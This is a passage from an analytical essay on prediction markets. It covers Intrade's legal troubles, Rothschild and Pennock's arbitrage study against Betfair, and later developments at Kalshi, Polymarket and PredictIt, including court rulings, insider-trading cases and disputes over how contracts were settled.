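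Rothschild had written in November that there was "no evidence of a net downside to users". This was defensible given what the public knew at the time. Reason's *Bets Are Off* (2013) pointed out that even the CFTC did not claim that Intrade had harmed or defrauded any American. But the payments had already happened, and customers had no way to see them. Evidence was lacking partly because no US regulator supervised the exchange, an arrangement Rothschild was defending. He also undercut his claim by arguing in the same article that traders already feared Intrade might not return their money.

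The losses seem to have been much smaller than The Economist expected. Rothschild and Pennock (2014), in *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets*, wrote that Intrade quickly repaid its American customers in full after the lawsuit and repaid everyone else in full in November 2013. Powell, however, describes a June 2014 notice that Intrade still planned to liquidate "all remaining customer accounts" by the end of that year. Both could be true if some customers had left their money there, but the notice makes it uncertain whether everyone had been repaid by November 2013.

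At a minimum, customers who stayed until March could not withdraw their money for about eight months. The Americans had left before the freeze because of the lawsuit, so the CFTC probably protected them, if only by accident. A license would have brought more supervision, but it would not have guaranteed that customers' money was safe. MF Global, a broker that The Economist compared to Intrade, had also dipped into clients' accounts, even though the CFTC regulated it.

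The case ended in 2018, when Lamberth ordered the companies to pay a $3 million penalty. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in District of Columbia Orders “Prediction Market” Companies to Pay* (2018), the agency had dropped the false-filing charge, and the companies had paid almost $250,000 to American customers in a settlement over their gains.

### The study of Intrade and Betfair

The fear that Intrade would not pay was central to Rothschild and Pennock's research. At 4 p.m. on 3 October 2012, a contract paying $1 if Romney won cost 19.6 cents on Betfair and could be sold for 29.8 cents on Intrade. Anyone who bought on Betfair and sold on Intrade would make 10.2 cents before fees, whoever won. Competition for this profit should have closed the gap.

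They tracked ten heavily traded contracts that both exchanges offered, including five on the winners of early primaries, and found that prices were misaligned in all ten. On all but two days of 2012, someone on Betfair was offering more for an Obama contract than it cost on Intrade. The gap exceeded five percentage points on 64 of the last 85 days of the campaign. Fees and lost interest would typically have cost a small trader about 3%, and at most about 6%.

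Published offers do not show how much traders would buy or sell at those prices, so Rothschild and Pennock placed their own trades. For eight days they chose at random which of two sets of contracts to trade and at what time. They bought and sold matching amounts, starting just above the best bid and raising their offer until they had all the shares they wanted. On six of the eight occasions there was a gap between the best bid and the lowest asking price, and on four of those six they paid less than the asking price. Twice they bought every share on offer at a price, and new offers replaced the old ones within minutes.

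They invested $3,686 and earned 6.38% over three months after fees. Their largest trade, of $1,841.80, made $135.51 and had no remaining effect on the gap by the end of the day. They estimated that a patient trader could have made $15,000 to $20,000 over the last months of the campaign, compared with $1,000 to $5,000 from taking only the published offers.

The randomized trades are good evidence that the profits were real and that a few thousand dollars would not remove them. The sample was small, though, and random timing cannot reveal why other traders left the money there. Rothschild and Pennock proposed three causes:

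- Small traders were put off by higher costs and by counterparty risk, the risk that an exchange would not pay them back.
- Large investors did not think tens of thousands of dollars worth their trouble.
- One large trader on Intrade held the gap open.

They also found prices within Intrade that contradicted each other. Before the New Hampshire primary, a trader could sell one contract on each candidate to finish second for a total of $1.082, although only one of the contracts could pay out $1. One morning in 2011, Obama's contract cost more than the Democratic Party's, even though the party could also win with someone else.

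Their remedy for these contradictions followed from Pennock's earlier work on combinatorial markets. An exchange would pool all the orders on an election and let a computer decide which to fill. Each order o has a maximum price p, a quantity q and a set of outcomes on which it pays $1 a share. The computer picks the fraction x of each order to fill, between 0 and 1, so that in every possible outcome

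Σ xq(I − p) ≤ 0,

where the sum covers all orders and I is 1 if the order pays in that outcome and 0 if it does not. The exchange can then never lose money. Suppose one trader bids 60 cents for 100 Obama shares and another bids 45 cents for 100 Romney shares. On Intrade the two bids could wait in separate queues. The pooled exchange would fill both, collect $105 and pay out at most $100. It could do nothing about a gap between itself and a competitor.

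### Could legal fear explain the gap?

In HuffPost, Rothschild wrote that counterparty risk, including the risk of legal trouble, was "a major reason" traders had not closed the gap with Betfair. In the more cautious October draft, he and Pennock described the risk as low, though more meaningful for small traders, and saw clear opportunities for institutions.

Their prices allow a rough check. At 1:45 p.m. on 16 August 2012, an Obama share cost $0.569 on Intrade, and traders on Betfair would pay $0.633 for one. Before fees, someone who bought one share and sold the other would have these results:

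| Trade | Obama wins | Obama loses |
|---|---|---|
| Buy on Intrade at $0.569 | +$0.431 | −$0.569 |
| Sell on Betfair at $0.633 | −$0.367 | +$0.633 |
| Total | +$0.064 | +$0.064 |

Intrade's failure to pay would cost the trader $1 if Obama won, but nothing extra if he lost, because the Intrade share would then be worthless anyway. If Obama's chance of winning is w and the chance of Intrade not paying a winning contract is d, the expected profit is 0.064 − wd. The trader breaks even on average when d = 0.064/w. If w is 60%, about midway between the two prices, the break-even d is about 11%. Betfair's highest fee would reduce that to about 9%. If the trader expected to recover half the money eventually, the break-even chance would double.

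The same calculation for 3 October gives about 14%, taking Romney's chance of losing as 75%. So a trader had to believe there was roughly a one-in-ten chance of default within three months to refuse the bet. That seems high for an exchange that had operated for more than a decade, and when Rothschild and Pennock presented the paper, their audiences generally thought a collapse unlikely. But the fear had some basis, since Full Tilt Poker had been unable to repay its customers in full after the US government took action against it in 2011. A trader with much of their savings at stake would also refuse the bet at a risk below 10%.

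Legal fears could therefore have kept many small traders from closing the gap, but they do not explain why it opened. Buyers and sellers on Intrade both had to leave money with the exchange, so a general fear of default gives no obvious reason for Romney contracts to cost more there than on Betfair. The 2008 election also counts against fear as the main cause. Betfair favored Obama more than Intrade did that year, by a similar margin, but the gap disappeared by mid-October even though Intrade's legal position was much the same.

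The large trader explains more. Rothschild and Pennock found that one trader's account supplied 35% of all the money backing Romney on Intrade in the final two weeks, even though the trader could have bought the same contracts on Betfair for 20–25% less. In October 2012 they had raised manipulation only as a possibility, but by 2014 they had the trading records and concluded that it had happened. The trader's large standing orders for Romney and against Obama had stopped Intrade's prices from responding to news. Rothschild and Sethi later calculated that the trader lost about $6.9 million. The motive is unknown, but they thought it plausible that the trader wanted to help Romney's fundraising, morale and turnout by making his chances look better.

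On election night the gap passed 23 percentage points. Even if Obama had been certain to win, fear alone could explain a gap that large only if traders thought there was a 23% chance that Intrade would not pay. The gap closed as soon as the trader withdrew the orders, just as voting ended in Colorado, although Intrade's legal position had not changed.

The law probably mattered more by limiting who could exploit the gap. Betfair barred Americans, a large part of Intrade's customers, so many of the people best placed to notice the gap could not legally make both trades. Europeans could, but they would have had to outbid someone prepared to lose millions.

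## Regulated and crypto markets since 2014, and how his case holds up

Americans can now trade event contracts on a larger scale than Intrade ever reached, though many states are trying to stop some of that trade. No public statement by Pennock since 2015 on PredictIt, Polymarket, Kalshi, the crypto market Augur or the CFTC's recent rules has come to light, although his blog or the CFTC's comment files may contain one. Rothschild's website carries a *Comment on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), but it was written in a personal capacity and is not evidence of Pennock's views. We can still use the newer markets to test the case that Pennock and Rothschild made in 2012.

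### From PredictIt to Kalshi

PredictIt began as a larger version of the Iowa markets. In October 2014, CFTC staff gave Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, a no-action letter for a political market. Each contract could have up to 5,000 traders, who could each put in up to $850. In August 2022 the staff withdrew the letter, saying the university had violated its terms. The Technology Policy Institute interviewed the site's operators on a podcast in January 2023, three weeks before the CFTC's deadline for closing it. PredictIt gave academics free data, which they would lose if it closed, as Rothschild had feared with Intrade. Traders sued, an appeals court kept the site open, and in 2025 the CFTC let it raise the $850 limit to $3,500.

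Polymarket, which opened in 2020, takes payment in a digital currency tied to the dollar. In January 2022 the CFTC ordered it to pay $1.4 million and close the markets that broke US law. The agency argued, as it had against Intrade, that the company was selling binary options without a license. Polymarket then barred Americans and ran its 2024 election markets from abroad. In 2025 it bought a small licensed exchange and returned to the US market.

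Kalshi had a license from the start and took the route Nadex had tried. In 2023 the CFTC used the veto power it had gained in 2010 to bar Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress, arguing that trading on an election was itself gaming. Kalshi sued. In September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb ruled that the veto depends on the event underlying the contract, and that an election is neither a game nor illegal. The court therefore never decided whether the contracts were contrary to the public interest, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, after the presidency had changed hands.

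Cobb rejected the interpretation that the CFTC had used to block Nadex's election contracts in 2012. Rothschild's complaint that the agency was blocking useful markets looks better in hindsight, at least for elections. The ruling does not justify Intrade's unlicensed gold and currency options.

### The states' challenge

Kalshi added sports contracts in early 2025, and regulators in Ohio and Tennessee threatened to enforce their states' gambling laws against it. The Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps on a licensed exchange, and Kalshi argued that its contracts were swaps, so the states could not regulate them. A federal judge in Ohio rejected this argument, while one in Tennessee accepted it.

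On 25 September 2026, three Sixth Circuit judges sided with the states in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026). They held that Kalshi had not shown that its sports contracts met the definition of a swap, and that even if the contracts did, the Act did not displace Ohio's or Tennessee's gambling laws. The full court has since refused to rehear the case, and no judge asked for a vote on rehearing, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Sixth Circuit Denies Kalshi Rehearing in Ohio, Tennessee Cases*.

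The Third Circuit had ruled the other way in April 2026 (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*). The Ninth Circuit has also ruled, and the three courts differ on whether a sports contract is a swap and on how far preemption reaches (Giovanetto, *Where The 3 Prediction Market Appellate Rulings Diverge*). The law professor Vladeck counted a 2–1 split and three petitions waiting at the Supreme Court in early November (2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*). One petition is New Jersey's, and 39 states and the District of Columbia have urged the justices to hear it (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*).

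The CFTC, which once sued Intrade, now defends the exchanges. In late October 2026 it sued Utah to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies.

The CFTC is also rewriting its rules. In February 2026 it withdrew a 2024 proposal that would have specified which contracts were contrary to the public interest. Its June 2026 proposal would define "gaming" and specify when a contract "involves" an activity, the two points that decided the 2024 Kalshi case. In October it also proposed to codify its authority over contracts on sports, politics and culture, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. Such a rule may not settle much, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that judges must interpret ambiguous statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's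 interpretation.

The outcome will affect election contracts as well as football ones. If federal law does not displace state gambling law even for swaps, a state that forbids betting on elections could try to enforce that ban against a licensed exchange. The sports contracts that made Kalshi large have put at risk the protection that forecasters wanted for political contracts.

### Forecasts in the 2024 election

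Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang, political scientists at Vanderbilt University, compared the Iowa Electronic Markets, PredictIt, Kalshi and Polymarket during the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. Their data covered more than 2,500 political contracts and over $2 billion of trades. PredictIt, despite its cap on stakes, beat chance more often than Kalshi or Polymarket did. This result doesn't support the idea that larger stakes reliably produce better forecasts, though the exchanges listed different questions, and an exchange with harder ones will look worse.

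Clinton and Huang also checked whether prices behaved as they would in an efficient market. If today's price already reflects what traders know, nobody should be able to predict tomorrow's change from today's, and important news should move all the exchanges together. They found that daily price changes were only weakly correlated across exchanges, or tended to reverse. This is a problem for the argument in HuffPost that markets beat polls because they react within minutes. If a price jumps on Monday and falls back on Tuesday, the market reacted quickly, but part of the reaction was noise.

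The best evidence from that election for using real money comes from a single trader. A Frenchman who called himself Théo bet more than $30 million on Trump through several Polymarket accounts and won tens of millions. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2024 that he had paid a polling firm to ask people how they expected their neighbors to vote, because he suspected that some Trump supporters would not admit their own choice. Hardly anyone would pay for a private poll to win points in a game, and the football experiment could not test this kind of incentive.

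One winning bet cannot show that his poll was right. The trader who propped up Romney's price on Intrade in 2012 also bet millions and made the forecast worse.

### Price gaps after Intrade

Rothschild had argued that counterparty risk, worsened by legal uncertainty, helped sustain the price gap between Intrade and Betfair. Intrade had closed long before the 2024 election, but Clinton and Huang found that identical contracts still had different prices on different exchanges, even in the most heavily traded races. Opportunities to profit from these gaps peaked in the last two weeks before the election.

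That timing is hard to explain by fear of default, because gaps caused by this fear should shrink as the vote approaches. Suppose traders think an exchange has a 10% chance of failing over three months. If the risk is spread evenly, the chance of failure in the last two weeks is about 1.6%. For a candidate with a 60% chance of winning, the three-month risk could justify a gap of about 6 cents on a $1 contract, but the two-week risk could justify only about 1 cent.

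Legal barriers could still have mattered by keeping traders apart. In 2024 Polymarket barred Americans and PredictIt capped their stakes. Kalshi had offered election contracts for only a month, and the CFTC's appeal might have closed them. Pennock and Rothschild could reasonably say that the same people have not yet been able to trade freely on several licensed exchanges during a presidential election. The 2028 race may be the first in which they can, if the Supreme Court allows it.

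### Size and harm

Rothschild had compared Wall Street's far larger trade with Intrade's contracts on Obama or Romney, which had a face value of $80 million. According to a Columbia Law School podcast (2026), worldwide trading on prediction markets was under $16 billion in 2024 and almost $64 billion in 2025, about 800 times the Intrade figure. The computer scientist Recht writes in *No One Buys Corn in the Corn Market* (2026) that trading on Kalshi and Polymarket grew another fivefold in 2026. These markets can no longer be defended as too small to bother with, even though volume overstates the money at risk. Exchanges often count a contract at its full $1 payout even if the buyer paid 5 cents, and the same dollar can change hands many times.

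A narrower version of the argument still holds. The credit default swaps that Rothschild used for comparison came to about 400 times the 2025 figure. More importantly, traders in most event contracts deposit their maximum possible loss before they trade, so if one goes bankrupt, the other side still gets paid. Before 2008, sellers of credit default swaps often had far too little money set aside, which is how their losses spread.

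The 2012 claim of "no evidence of a net downside to users" is harder to defend now. An 18-year-old can trade sports contracts, while most states require sports bettors to be 21 (AIBM, 2026). The exchanges also offer parlays, which combine several bets into one and are common at ordinary sportsbooks. State gaming taxes do not apply if the exchanges' reading of federal law is right.

Some customers have also lost money in disputes over what happened. Rothschild had praised Intrade for careful contract definitions, but Pennock's warning that describing an event completely is "harder than it seems" has held up better. Polymarket has left many disputed outcomes to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. In March 2025 they declared that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with Trump, although it had not yet signed one, after a single holder cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket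 admitted that the outcome was not what its users expected, but refused refunds. A few months later token holders decided that Volodymyr Zelensky had not worn a suit, in a market with more than $200 million of trading, although many news reports had described his outfit as one. A licensed exchange has to file its settlement rules with the CFTC, which gives an aggrieved customer somebody to complain to, but those rules can still contain vague words such as "suit".

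### Insiders

The most serious new evidence concerns people who bet using inside information. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Would it be fair if you could bet* (2026), the Justice Department accused a soldier who took part in the operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro of making more than $400,000 on Polymarket by betting on it. A White House teleprompter operator made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on which words Trump would say. In February 2026, the CFTC's enforcement staff issued an advisory on prediction markets after a licensed exchange closed two cases of alleged insider trading by its own members.

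The teleprompter case appears in *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become* (Platypus Economics, 2026), apparently by Justin Wolfers, Pennock's coauthor on the football experiment. He now worries that markets "can simply stop working" if every trader might be trading against someone like the operator, and he wants regulation to make trading fairer.

A simple model shows how insiders take money from ordinary traders. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens, and everyone without inside information puts the chance at 50%. A dealer quotes one price to buyers and another to sellers, and trades with whoever comes next. One trader in ten is an insider who knows the outcome, and the other nine buy or sell at random. The probability that the next trader buys is 0.1 + 0.9/2, or 55%, if the event is going to happen, and 45% if it is not. A dealer who sees a purchase should therefore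 raise the estimate to 55%, and must charge at least 55 cents to avoid losing money on average. By the same reasoning, the dealer can pay sellers at most 45 cents. Ordinary traders lose an average of 5 cents per contract to the insiders. If three traders in ten are insiders, the prices become 65 and 35 cents, and most ordinary people would be wise not to trade.

Some economists, including Robin Hanson, have long replied that insiders are good for a forecasting market because they bring it the best information. The model partly supports this, since the purchase moved the estimate from 50% to 55%, which is the right direction on average. For a question like next quarter's sales, a sponsor may well want insiders to trade. The argument is much weaker for a military raid, where a more accurate public forecast could get soldiers killed. The argument also depends on ordinary traders continuing to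 trade even though they lose money.

Other traders try to change the event or the reports of it. Servan-Schreiber mentions manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists, and takes them as another reason to prefer play money. Defenders can argue with some justification that the insider cases came to light because somebody was checking, and that better supervision is the answer. According to Gayed's *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (2026), the CFTC replaced temporary letters in November 2026 with permanent reporting rules that require traders to be identified. But the argument for supervision only defends regulated markets, and the 2012 article defended an exchange that no American regulator supervised.

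### Was the law the main obstacle?

Supporters of legalization generally assumed that useful markets would grow if the government stopped restricting them. Nick Whitaker and Zachary Mazlish disputed this in *Why prediction markets aren't popular* (2024). They divided potential traders into savers, gamblers and professionals. Savers want their wealth to grow, but prediction markets only move money from losers to winners. Gamblers want quick, exciting results, which few policy questions provide. Professionals make money from the mistakes of the other two groups, so they have little reason to trade if those groups don't.

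The problem is worse for contracts that take longer to settle. A trader who pays 50 cents for a contract worth 55 expects to make 10%. That is an excellent return on a game this Sunday, but on a question that takes two years to settle it is only about 4.9% a year, with a good chance of losing the whole stake. Exchanges can soften this by paying interest on deposits, as Kalshi began to do in 2024, though the trader still bears the risk.

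The growth since 2024 shows that Whitaker and Mazlish underrated how much the law mattered. Worldwide trading quadrupled in 2025, the year Kalshi added sports, even without a presidential election. But the growth also supports their account of who wants to trade. Sports is the biggest category, according to the newsletter Fintech Brain Food, and by late 2025 it made up roughly nine-tenths of trading on Kalshi. Some of that demand already existed, since Kalshi gave people in states without legal sportsbooks a way to bet.

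Even if only 5% of the 2025 total had gone into politics and economics, that would be $3.2 billion, or 40 times the face value of Intrade's presidential contracts. The Reason Foundation's *Prediction markets for the future* (Rich, 2026) argues that such markets help people forecast events and manage financial risks, and that conflicting state and federal rules threaten them. Masse's old point about TradeSports may also apply, since sports bettors who already have an account can easily move to the election markets.

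The problem is that traders put most of their money on a few famous questions that pollsters and journalists already cover. Crane and Strumpf found that Kalshi's thinly traded contracts on individual House races did worse in 2024 than a poll-based model. Pennock ran into the same problem in 2008, when his Intrade contracts on search-engine market shares attracted almost no traders, even though Americans could in practice use the site.

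Pennock's research suggests a way around weak demand, which is for someone who wants the forecast to pay for it. With Hanson's automated market maker, the sponsor of a yes-or-no question chooses a number b and can lose at most b × ln 2. A sponsor willing to risk $1,000 would set b at about 1,443. If the price starts at 50% and a trader discovers that the true chance is 75%, the trader's expected profit from correcting it is

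b × (0.75 ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.5)) ≈ $189.

That would pay for an afternoon of reading. The sponsor would have to risk about $106,000 to cover a private poll that costs $20,000. In 2008 Hanson blamed the cost of legal approval for the lack of markets on modest questions. Most of that cost is gone now that licensed exchanges can certify their own contracts, but few sponsors have offered to pay for the forecasts.
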